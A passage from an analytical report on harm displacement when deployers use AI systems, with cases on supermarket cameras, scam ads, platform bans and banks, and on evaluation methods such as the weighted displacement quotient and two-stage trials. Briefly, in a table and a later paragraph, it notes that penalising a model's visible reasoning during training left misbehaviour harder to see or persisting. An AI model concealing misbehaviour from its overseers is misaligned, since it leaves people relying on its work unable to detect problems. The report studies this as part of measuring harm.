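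**Protection is partial.** If every target has the same protection, changing targets gains the offender nothing, though changing methods still might.

Applied to shops, scams and posts, these conditions give different predictions:

| | Shop theft | Online scams | Abusive or false posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Lasting for resellers and people with addictions, weak for casual thieves | Lasting, because scammers want money | Lasting for a committed minority, weak for many readers |
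| Substitutes | Nearby shops with similar goods | Other countries, platforms and payment routes | Close if a similar site exists, poor if the alternative has little audience |
| Cost of switching | A walk or a drive | Very low, especially if software moves the advertisement | Very low between pages, higher between platforms |
| Protection | Some shops | Some countries and types of payment | Usually one platform |
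| Likely result | Partial displacement, mostly nearby | Substantial displacement, often far away | Little after a large platform closes a forum, much more if similar pages or sites remain |

For shop theft, this suggests looking first at the nearest shops without cameras, and at goods that are easy to resell. The Center doubts that a casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket would travel to a distant one. The extra distance would matter little to organised thieves who already drive from town to town. Two chains with identical cameras could therefore displace very different amounts of theft, depending on who had been stealing from them.

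Street crime figures are a poor guide to how many scams move. Many of those studies looked only a block or two away, because burglars and muggers tend to stay near places they know. A scammer can reach victims in a distant country as easily as those nearby, so a check confined to neighbouring countries could miss most of the movement. If every country required verification, more scammers would probably change method instead of moving to another country, by using false documents or unpaid posts.

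For posts, the predictions agree with what happened on Facebook, Reddit and Parler, but this is a weak test because those results were already known. A better test would be to predict, before a platform announces its next ban, where users will go.

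## Is it a specification failure by the deployer?

When a number falls and the harm does not, critics often conclude that the organisation gave its AI system the wrong goal. If scam advertisements move from Taiwan to Brazil, for example, somebody should have told the system to reduce scams everywhere. In a specification failure, a system meets its stated goal, but the goal was not what people wanted or needed. To blame the deployer for one, a critic has to establish four premises:

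1. The deployer chose the target.
2. The target differed from the harm.
3. A better target was available.
4. If the harm moved elsewhere, the deployer was able to count it there and had a duty to do so.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing, more appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on nearly 50,000 Black and White patients.

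The algorithm scored patients by how much their care would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but it understated how ill Black patients were. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The score understated Black patients' illness because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on them than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poorer access to care, discrimination and distrust of doctors as possible reasons for the lower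 spending.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
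| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This made the scores much less biased, but the study did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

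Doctors had the final say on many patients, yet they hardly corrected the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Human review is a weak safeguard against a wrong target if the reviewers start from a ranking based on that target.

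This was a specification failure, but the deployer was only partly to blame. The manufacturer had chosen cost as the target, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that cost is not necessarily a naive choice, because hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers. The fourth premise does not apply, because the patients who lost out were the hospital's own.

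### Failures that a new target does not cure

A better target gives the available places to people who need them more, but it does not add places. In the hospital's data, even the group that the model picked by chronic conditions accounted for only 14.8% of all the chronic conditions among patients.

The prediction-access ratio in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two remedies by dividing the benefit of a small increase in capacity by the benefit of a small improvement in prediction. Suppose a city could either screen more households and find 30 more in need, or improve its model and find 10 more. The ratio is 3, so the city should be willing to pay up to three times as much for the extra screening as for the better model.

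Capacity is the main problem in housing support for homeless people in the United States. Many cities used a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT to decide who should get help first. According to Liu and colleagues, caseworkers spent about an hour asking each person sensitive questions, but the tool never received extra resources to support its use at scale. Evaluations found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were, and its developer announced that cities should phase it out. Better questions might have made the order of help fairer, but they would not have increased the number of people housed.

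People can also disagree about which target is better. Suppose one person has a 60% risk of becoming homeless again, which support would reduce to 55%, and another has a 40% risk, which support would reduce to 20%. Ranking people by their risk without support puts the first person ahead, while ranking them by how many percentage points support would take off that risk puts the second ahead. Liu and colleagues think there can be good reasons for either, but want institutions to make the choice openly.

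The usual methods for estimating R₀ − R₁ assume that what an institution does to one person does not affect anyone else. This assumption can fail with cameras and patrols. If staff turn a thief away and he steals from the shop across the road, the calculation counts a success at the first shop and treats the second as unaffected. A deployer could therefore adopt a much more sophisticated target and still miss displaced harm.

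### Who chose the target

A company can arrive at a target without anyone deliberately choosing it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at an American technology company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Over the course of the project, that goal changed several times:

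quality of the lead → whether a particular dealer would finance the person → the person's credit score → whether the score was above 500

Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team switched to credit scores. It had scores for only about 10% of the leads, and these came as overlapping ranges, so the team settled for a single cut-off. The model did barely better than chance for scores near 500, and the company halted the project. If the project had gone ahead, the company might never have sent dealers anyone with a score below 500, even if some dealers would have lent to them.

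The team did not explicitly debate the ethics of any of this. Passi and Barocas found that business needs and the cost and availability of data had far more influence. They saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company, though evidence from one company cannot show how common they are. Their account makes the deployer's choice of target less damning, but the deployer still bears some responsibility, because at each step somebody accepted a substitute and could have written down what it left out.

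Language models now make some of these choices. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk in child welfare, health care and employment. Past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. For instance, an agency's investigation and help may have made a child safer. A risk model trained on such records can rate similar children as low-risk, and the agency may then leave them without help. One remedy is to train only on cases where the agency did not step in, provided the recorded facts explain why it helped some families and not others.

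Without a hint in the prompt, the six earlier models never dealt with this in child welfare or health care. The five newer ones did so in 23% of their child-welfare responses and 2% of their health-care responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate was 99–100%. The newer models nearly always succeeded with just a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes.

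Reading a model's explanation is not a sufficient check. Without a hint, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses acknowledged the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favour. Their own experiment did not test whether a model would choose cost as a stand-in for need. Still, if a few sentences of context can prevent an error, a deployer that leaves them out has little reason to blame the model.

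In some of the five cases, too, the deployer did not choose the target. Japanese regulators chose the searches, and Meta's staff then tried to clear the results. Banks look for money laundering because the law requires it, though TD Bank itself decided which transactions to leave unmonitored. Google penalised its model's written reasoning by accident. The supermarkets and social media platforms had more control, at least over the figures they chose to publicise.

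### How far the target was from the harm

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that the target a model predicts nearly always differs from what people care about, because they can rarely observe what they care about directly. A court cannot observe crime, so it predicts arrests. The deployer's goal may also differ from society's, as when the police want to issue more speeding tickets and the public wants safer roads.

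Their paper is about systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that person. The researchers found 47 apparent examples and studied eight closely, including the hospital algorithm. They concluded that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. Most of the systems in the five cases fall outside the definition, but the point about targets still applies to them. Facial recognition, for instance, identifies people whom staff have already listed, and moderation software judges posts that people have already written.

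If every target differs from the harm to some extent, a difference alone cannot prove a specification failure. The size of the difference matters, and so does whether pressure on the target makes it larger. A count of assaults in a shop is close to the harm there. The number of scams that a known search returns may have been a fair guide to scams on Facebook until Meta's staff began deleting the results.

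Wang and colleagues also argue that developers cannot easily fix the flaws they list by redesigning the system, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases due to the choice of target are fixable. The 84% reduction supports Obermeyer and colleagues on that one flaw, at least when somebody already records a better measure. But it does not address Wang and colleagues' other objections, including that an accurate prediction can lead to a poor decision. A university may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not help if the student is about to move to another city.

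Some of the deployers in the five cases had a better target available. Social media platforms that publicise removals of harmful content can also estimate its prevalence. Banks that count alerts can also measure how much money their customers lose, although this works less well for money laundering. Google had a comparable training run in which the grader had no access to the model's reasoning.

The supermarkets had a harder choice, since a shared watchlist would make displaced theft easier to trace but reduce privacy somewhat. Before choosing a metric, a retailer also has to decide what "safer" means. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend first justifying a specific interpretation of the general concept, and then justifying the measure chosen for that interpretation. "Safer shops" could mean fewer assaults on the retailer's own staff or less crime in the neighbourhood. The number of incidents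 in the retailer's own stores measures assaults on its staff well but neighbourhood crime poorly.

### Harm outside the deployer's boundary

A deployer's duty to count harm elsewhere depends partly on how the harm got there. A householder who fits a good lock is not usually to blame if a burglar breaks in next door, because the burglar chose to. But in Taiwan's case, Meta's own software moved the blocked ads to other countries on its platforms. Whatever the law requires, it is hard to see why the company should count only the reduction in Taiwan.

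Other deployers can see less of the harm because it may move to a rival's shop, another bank or another website. They have less of a duty to measure this movement, but they also have less evidence that it didn't happen.

| Case | Symptom | Harm | Evidence of movement | Who chose the measure | Who bears the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets | Incidents logged in stores with cameras | Theft and violence in any shop | No published counts from nearby shops | The retailers, in New Zealand with an outside evaluator | Possibly staff and owners of other shops |
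| Scam advertisements | Scams that a known search returns | Money people lose to scams | Strong: Meta's staff described ads and harm moving to other countries | Regulators in Japan, then Meta | Users the searches do not protect, and those in countries without verification |
| Social media posts | Posts removed | Exposure to abuse and falsehoods, and any violence that follows | Mixed: roughly complete for Parler, limited for several Reddit forums | The platforms | Users of less moderated sites and the people they target |
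| Banks | Alerts | Fraud and money laundering | Some: UK losses from exempt international scams nearly tripled in two years | The banks, under legal duties to monitor | Victims without a refund, and banks that pay refunds |
| AI training | Visible misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in use, visible or not | Little: it mostly became harder to see or persisted in some settings | The developers, in Google's case by accident | People who rely on the model's work |

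The argument for a specification failure is strongest against Meta, because its staff knew that scams would move and universal verification was available as a remedy. For TD Bank, the first three premises hold and the fourth is unnecessary, because the suspicious transactions passed through the bank itself.

For the supermarkets, the fourth premise holds only for stores whose records they can see. The platforms had a better measure of harm on their own sites, but often couldn't count harm on other sites. Google never intended to penalise the reasoning, so the first premise fails if choosing requires intent. Google was still responsible for how it set up the training.

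### Why effort goes to what is measured

Even an organisation that knows its measure is incomplete may work only on what it measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with a model of a worker who has several tasks. They start from a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests left out.

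Suppose a worker spends *m* hours on a task that the employer can measure and *u* hours on one that it cannot. The two tasks are equally tiring, so the worker minds only the total, *m* + *u*, and is happy to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, only hours spent on *m* earn it, so the worker spends no time on *u*, however small the bonus. If the job is worthless without some *u*, the best contract is a fixed wage. The worker then has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks.

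Usually the two tasks compete less completely. Let *B*ₘ be the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*ᵤ the value of an extra hour on the other, and *k* the hours of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. If the bonus exposes the worker to no risk, the best rate is:

bonus per measured hour = *B*ₘ − *kB*ᵤ

Suppose an extra hour spent watching for known thieves prevents £10 of harm in a shop, and an hour spent working with neighbouring shops prevents £15 of harm across the area. If each hour of watching takes half an hour from the work with neighbours, the best bonus for that hour is £10 − £7.50 = £2.50. If it takes 40 minutes, the best bonus is £10 − £10 = £0. A chain that looked only at its own log would pay £10 in both cases.

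By the same formula, a bonus for measured work does no damage if that work makes the other task easier. In that case, *k* is negative and the best bonus rises above £10. AI can have this effect. HSBC's new system raised fewer false alarms, which gave its investigators more time for each remaining alert. But a bank loses that extra time if it cuts its staff as soon as the alerts fall.

The model applies at several levels, since a vendor works for a store manager, the manager works for a chain, and the chain is supposed to serve a public interest when it asks people to accept cameras. The model assumes that the person in charge knows what the unmeasured work is worth, but with displaced harm, they often don't. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A chain could do this by giving a separate team a fixed budget to look for effects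 outside the stores that have cameras, and not judging that team by the stores' logs.

### Mistakes, interests and other explanations

A deployer's response after learning about the gap can help show whether it chose the wrong target by mistake or because that target was convenient. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm checked the researchers' finding and worked with them on a new target. Despite its staff's warnings, Meta continued to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. If "wanted" in the definition of specification failure means what the deployer wanted, Meta's policy may have been a success, even though it failed to meet users' needs.

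This test is not entirely fair to Meta, because its correction would have cost far more than the manufacturer's. The manufacturer could keep most of its existing model and change what it predicted, whereas Meta's staff estimated that universal verification would cost the company billions of dollars. A manufacturer facing such a bill might have hesitated too. So while better information can correct a mistake, an organisation that profits from the wrong target needs a reason to change it, such as Taiwan's fines or the British refund rule.

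Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare the choice of metrics with greenwashing, in which a company discloses only the environmental figures that make it look good. Such a company may specify its target well and meet it, but it has chosen a figure that looks better than the right measure would.

Sometimes the target is sound but counts too few of the effects. Journey time was a reasonable target for the navigation apps that sent traffic through residential streets, but they counted only each driver's own trip. This is still a specification failure, because choosing which effects to count is part of the specification. Counting the effects on other people would reveal the harm, though the deployer might then have to accept a worse result for its own customers.

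Opponents can also make a good target obsolete. Banks were right to stop criminals from using stolen card details, but criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing passcodes. Keeping the original goal unchanged might then have become a mistake. Ordinary people can also adapt to a target. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from them. Patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

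In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) goes further, arguing without data that many individually correct actions can add up to harm, whatever the objective.

A deployer may also choose the right target and buy a product that misses it. In 2017 Epic, a large American health software company, released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy score of 0.76–0.83. This score is the chance that the tool rates a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it, so a coin flip would score 0.5. According to Wang and colleagues, outside researchers measured 0.63 in 2021. Liu and colleagues report that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The hospitals that bought it had specified the right goal, but they could have tested Epic's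 claim on their own patients.

Regulators can also specify the wrong thing. The Japanese regulators relied on a test that Meta could predict. If they had varied the search terms or asked users what they had seen, Meta would have had more reason to reduce scams in general. Meta's method worked because the test was weak, but that does not excuse Meta for setting out to hide problematic ads from regulators.

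### What deployers can fairly say in their defence

The best defence of a supermarket is that it has a duty to protect its cashiers today. If a man assaulted one of them last month, the manager does not need to know where he will go next before refusing him entry. The manager also cannot treat an addiction, raise benefits or close the market for stolen spirits. A moderator who deletes a threat and a bank that stops a payment are in a similar position. If they all waited for someone to remove the cause, people they could have protected would be hurt in the meantime.

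This is a good argument for acting, particularly since often only part of the harm moves elsewhere. It is weaker when the deployer's own system sends the harm to other people, or when the deployer profits from the harm that remains. It also doesn't justify claims broader than the argument itself. A supermarket that defends its cameras as protection for its own staff can rely on its own incident log, if the log is accurate, but to claim that it is reducing crime, it needs to know what happened in other shops.

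The difference matters because deployers use these results to justify burdens on other people. Foodstuffs announced that a 16% fall in serious harm justified its use of facial recognition. But the cameras scanned every shopper's face, and the vast majority were not on a watchlist. If half of the prevented incidents happened elsewhere, the public got half the benefit for the same intrusion. The trial might still have been worthwhile, but we can't tell from the 16% figure.

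Wang and colleagues would make developers prove that their predictive systems are not harmful. Applied strictly to security measures, a rule like this could require a corner shop to prove that its camera had not displaced any theft to elsewhere in town. It would be fairer to ask for more evidence from deployers that make larger claims and have better access to data. A corner shop can report that it had fewer thefts without proving anything more. Foodstuffs already has the logs of its neighbouring stores, and Meta presumably has records of how much each advertiser spent in each country before and after verification.

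## How an evaluation can tell displacement from reduction

Foodstuffs and Meta have records of what happened outside the stores and countries they protected, but an evaluator has to choose the right comparison for those records. An ordinary trial estimates a treatment's effect as the difference in outcomes between units that received it and units that did not. This works for a headache pill, because one patient's pill does not affect another patient's headache. It fails when treating one unit changes the outcome of another, which is called interference.

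Vaccine researchers often deal with interference, where treating one person affects another person's outcome, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect other children. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that causal inference generally assumes no interference, and that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases. It also fails when protecting one shop sends thieves to the next, although in that case the neighbours are harmed rather than protected.

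### Thirty invented stores

Suppose a retailer puts AI cameras in ten of its stores. An evaluator collects incident logs from those stores and from twenty stores without the cameras, ten nearby and ten in distant towns.

| Ten stores in each group | Incidents in the year before | Incidents in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI cameras | 1,000 | 700 | 300 fewer |
| Nearby, without cameras | 1,000 | 1,150 | 150 more |
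| Distant, without cameras | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

Suppose also that the displaced thieves can't reach the distant stores, and that all the stores would have followed the same trend without the cameras. Each group would then have stayed at 1,000 incidents. The direct effect is 300 fewer incidents in the stores with cameras, and the net effect is 150 fewer, because 150 moved to the nearby stores. An evaluator who used the nearby stores as the control group would add their rise of 150 to the fall of 300 and report 450 fewer incidents, three times the net effect.

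The usual notation hides the mistake. It writes a store's outcome as Y(1) with cameras and Y(0) without, as if only the store's own cameras mattered. In general, the outcome of store *i* is Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ), where zᵢ is the store's own treatment and z₋ᵢ is the treatment of all the others. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* uses similar notation for vaccination. A simpler version is enough here. Let Y(a, b) be the incidents in ten stores, where a is 1 if those stores have cameras and b is 1 if any stores in the area do. Then:

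Comparison with nearby stores: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 700 − 1,150 = −450

Effect on the stores with cameras: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 700 − 1,000 = −300

Effect on their neighbours: Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 1,150 − 1,000 = +150

The first line equals the second minus the third, so the plain comparison is right only when the neighbours are unaffected. Using a thousand stores of each kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error. Assigning the cameras at random would not remove it either, as long as thieves could move from the stores with cameras to the stores without them.

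If the benefits had instead spread to the nearby stores and lowered their incidents to 900, the comparison would have shown a reduction of 200, less than both the direct effect of 300 and the net effect of 400.

Not all statisticians call the 300 the "direct effect". Hudgens and Halloran set out a widely used framework in 2008. According to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), they use "direct effect" for the effect of changing one unit's treatment while everyone else's stays the same, which is the 450 in the example. They call the 300 the total effect and the 150 the indirect effect. A report of a "direct effect" of 450 could therefore be technically correct and still mislead nearly every manager. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) uses clearer names, "primary" for the 300 and "spillover" for the 150.

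### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists often summarise such figures in a single number. Bowers and Johnson proposed the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). Let A be the incidents in the treated stores, B those in the nearby stores and C those in the distant ones, with 0 for the year before and 1 for the year after:

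WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

For the thirty stores:

WDQ = (1,150/1,000 − 1,000/1,000) ÷ (700/1,000 − 1,000/1,000) = 0.15 ÷ −0.30 = −0.5

The numerator measures the change nearby and the denominator measures the change in the treated stores, both relative to the distant stores. The minus sign indicates displacement, and the 0.5 means the rise nearby was half as large as the fall in the treated stores. Dividing by C removes the general trend. If a general rise in crime had doubled all three final counts, to 1,400, 2,300 and 2,000, the quotient would still be −0.5.

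The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, explains how to read other values:

| WDQ | Meaning, if incidents fell in the treated area |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Benefits spread, and were larger nearby than in the treated area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Benefits spread, but were smaller nearby |
| 0 | No sign of either |
| Between −1 and 0 | Harm moved, but less than the treated area gained |
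| Below −1 | Harm moved, and outweighed the gain |

The guide works through a real project in Lancashire, England, that combined enforcement, better lighting and fencing, and youth work in a poor neighbourhood. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The guide prints a quotient of 0.41, but these counts give 0.26. Both values suggest that benefits spread to the surrounding area. A second formula, the total net effect, gives the number of crimes prevented. It came to about 131 in Lancashire and comes to 150 for the thirty stores.

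The quotient becomes erratic when the treated area hardly changes, and it has no margin of error. If the stores with cameras had fallen only to 990 and the nearby stores had risen to 1,015, the quotient would be −1.5, which looks like severe displacement but could easily be noise. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) treats it as a descriptive measure and notes that Bowers and Johnson meant it to identify possible displacement, not to measure its absolute size.

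### Margins of error, and displacement spread thin

*A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) replaces the ratio with a difference. The test adds the changes in crime in the treated and nearby areas, then subtracts the changes in two control areas, one matched to each. If crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, the variance of the result is the sum of the eight before and after counts.

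Suppose the evaluator finds a second group of ten distant stores, which also stays at 1,000 incidents. The variance of the net effect is then 7,850, so its standard error is √7,850, or about 89. The same method gives a margin of error for each part. The last row shows the result if the same 150 incidents moved to 300 stores instead of ten, with another 300 distant stores as controls.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
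|---|---|---|
| Stores with cameras | 300 fewer | 419 fewer to 181 fewer |
| Ten nearby stores | 150 more | 24 more to 276 more |
| Net effect | 150 fewer | 324 fewer to 24 more |
| The same displacement over 300 stores | 150 more | 529 fewer to 829 more |

With ten nearby stores, the evaluator can tell that some incidents moved, but can't quite rule out that the cameras only moved incidents elsewhere. If the displaced incidents are spread over 300 stores, they add half an incident to each store's usual 100. The evaluator can't detect that increase, and couldn't have detected one even if all 300 prevented incidents had moved. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator would need about 20 years of logs from before the cameras and another 20 from after.

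The real margins would be even wider, because crime counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Small trials have the same difficulty even without displacement. Wheeler and Ratcliffe calculate that if each area has around five crimes, a project would have to prevent more than 12 for the result to be statistically significant. A finding of "no significant displacement" from a small trial, or from a very large surrounding area, is therefore almost worthless without its confidence interval.

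### Choosing the catchment area

The evaluator can avoid some of this problem by deciding where harm is likely to go and looking there first. The COPS Office says a catchment area should be a place where harm can reasonably be expected to move, should be in proportion to the size of the treated area, and should not overlap with any other project or comparison area. It also suggests trying more than one size.

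Cahill measured crime in two rings around each of five public housing sites being rebuilt in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. The first ring extended 1,000 feet from the site, and the second covered the next 1,000 feet. Combining the rings could have masked a rise in crime near the site if crime had changed little in the larger outer ring. The results in Milwaukee were mixed, with some signs of displacement, while those in Washington fairly consistently suggested that benefits had spread.

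Distance is not always the best guide to where a problem will move. In an example from the COPS Office, trouble in a park may move to another park several blocks away instead of to the streets in between. For a supermarket, the catchment might include the nearest shops that sell spirits, whoever owns them. For scam advertisements blocked in Taiwan, it would be the other countries that the same advertisers had selected. Campaigns that never included Taiwan could serve as an imperfect comparison, because they compete with the rerouted ads for the same advertising space.

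A catchment with distant controls is the cheapest design because it can often use existing records. It identifies both the direct and the net effect, provided the catchment and the distant stores would otherwise have followed the same trend. Several years of earlier logs can make that assumption more plausible but can't prove it. Unless the retailer also gets data from its rivals, it can't detect thieves who moved to their stores.

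*Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* argues that conventional studies are unlikely to be powerful tests of displacement, partly because researchers design them to find the main effect. It uses a well-known policing experiment in Minneapolis as its example.

### Randomising whole towns

An evaluator can randomly assign cameras to whole towns instead of individual stores and count incidents in every shop in each town. If a thief moves to a shop across the street, the town's total still includes those incidents. If the stores with cameras and those nearby make up one town, its incidents fall from 2,000 to 1,850, and comparing it with towns assigned no cameras gives the net effect of 150 directly.

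This design depends on partial interference, which means that effects can spread within a group but not between groups. Towns work as groups if shoplifters travel on foot, but not if gangs drive from one town to another. Group boundaries are harder to draw online. When a platform tests a new feed on randomly chosen users, the effects can spill over to users with the old feed. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* addresses this problem.

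The main drawback of randomising by town is lower statistical power. A chain with 300 stores in 30 towns has only 30 units to randomise instead of 300. If a town's largest employer closes, theft may rise in all ten of the chain's stores there at once, so those ten stores provide much less information than ten stores in separate towns.

Town totals also combine the gain in some stores with the loss in others. If the retailer puts cameras in all its stores in a town, the trial can estimate the benefit of full coverage, but it can't show whether partial coverage would have harmed the stores left out.

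### Randomising coverage

Hudgens and Halloran's framework includes a two-stage design that can distinguish displacement from reduction. The evaluator first randomly chooses what share of units to treat in each group, then randomly chooses which units in the group to treat. The evaluator can then compare untreated units in groups with some treatment to units in groups with none.

In the best-known example, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a French programme that gave unemployed graduates under 30 intensive help from private agencies. The agencies received part of their fee only when a client found a job lasting at least six months, and more if the client was still employed six months later. But if the number of jobs is fixed in the short run, a graduate who gets one may have taken a job that another applicant would otherwise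 have got.

The trial had two stages:

1. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they drew lots for which market would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible graduates.
2. Within each market, they drew lots for which graduates would get the offer.

Eight months later, among those who had no job at the start, the chances of having a stable job differed as follows:

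| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Offered the programme, compared with others in the same markets | 2.5 percentage points higher |
| Not offered it, compared with people in markets without the programme | 2.1 points lower |
| Offered it, compared with people in markets without the programme | About 0.4 points higher |

An ordinary trial would have measured only the first number, the gap between the treated group and the control group. Most of that gap arose because the programme made the control group do worse, as in the comparison with nearby stores.

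Only 43% of the unemployed graduates who got the offer enrolled, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. For every 1,000 participants, the ordinary comparison gives 57 additional people in long-term jobs, while comparison with the markets that had no programme gives 36. There were about 2,300 non-participants in the same markets for every 1,000 participants, and 48 of them missed out on jobs. On these estimates, the programme left 12 fewer people in jobs. The researchers warn against relying on this negative figure, because its margin of error includes zero, but they could not find a net benefit. They calculated that €100,000 spent on the programme produced no net jobs, although it would have appeared to produce 9.7 if they had ignored the non-participants who missed out.

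The evidence of displacement was fairly weak. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers could not tell whether it grew with coverage. Eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so raising coverage from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers who were offered the programme by less than ten percentage points. A supermarket chain that owns a fifth of a town's shops would have the same difficulty detecting displacement. The loss was larger in weak labour markets, as the researchers' theory predicted, which makes displacement more believable. The results also depended on when they were measured, because the programme's effect on employment had disappeared after 12 months.

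A retailer with enough towns could copy the design. Comparing stores without cameras in half-covered towns with stores in towns that have no cameras would show how much harm had moved. Varying the coverage would also show whether displacement shrinks as fewer unprotected stores remain. A trial at a single level of coverage can't show this, because the overall effect is an average of the effects on treated and untreated stores, weighted by coverage. In the example, half the stores have cameras, so the average per ten stores is ½ × (−300) + ½ × 150 = −75, or 150 fewer incidents across all twenty. At full coverage, both numbers could be different.

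Analysts often simplify the calculation by assuming that only the share of treated neighbours matters, not which neighbours they are. This assumption is doubtful for shops, since cameras across the road probably matter more than cameras across town. Hudgens and Halloran needed such an assumption to calculate valid margins of error, according to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020). *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) reports that later statisticians found cautious margins that don't require it.

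Two-stage trials need many separate groups and a deployer willing to leave some without the system. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* says that researchers rarely conduct them. But they are possible outside wealthy countries. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes one in Honduras, where researchers randomly chose what share of each village's households would receive a health programme, and then which households.

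### Staggering the rollout

A company that intends to install a system everywhere can still choose the order at random. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising the timing of access and using those who get the system later as the control group. This costs little, and everyone eventually gets the system. Sainsbury's could have chosen at random which towns got facial recognition first.

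However, the order should be randomized by town rather than by store. Suppose the retailer in the example installs cameras in the ten nearby stores a year after the first ten, when the nearby stores have 1,150 incidents. If the cameras reduce that to 700, the evaluator will record a fall of 450, although 150 of it only reverses the increase caused by the first cameras. The retailer might conclude that its cameras had become 50% more effective.

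Staggering also gives the evaluator a limited period in which to look for displacement. If the cameras are displacing incidents, stores still waiting for cameras should have more incidents soon after nearby stores get theirs. A rise that follows the installations from town to town is better evidence of displacement than one that starts everywhere at once. After the last town gets its cameras, no untreated stores remain for comparison, and slow displacement, such as a gang learning a new method, may appear only then.

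### Following people and accounts

All these designs count harm by place, but an evaluator can instead follow the people or accounts that caused it. The COPS Office suggests checking whether known offenders from the treated area appear in observations or arrest reports from nearby. This can reveal displacement spread too thinly to show in any store's total, because the evaluator is looking for 100 particular people instead of an extra half an incident per store.

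An evaluation that tracks people still needs a comparison group. Suppose 40 of 100 people whom the stores barred appear in other shops' records within six months. Some of them would have stolen there anyway. If 25 of 100 similar offenders from towns without cameras also appear in other shops' records, the cameras probably account for about 15 of the 40. In the studies of Reddit's bans, the matched users were the comparison group.

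Online companies could follow offenders more easily than shops could. Meta could follow an advertiser's spending from country to country, and a bank that had shut down a mule account could follow the account that had been sending it money. But a scammer who opens a new account under a false name will seem to have stopped. Following accounts also misses new offenders who take over from the old ones.

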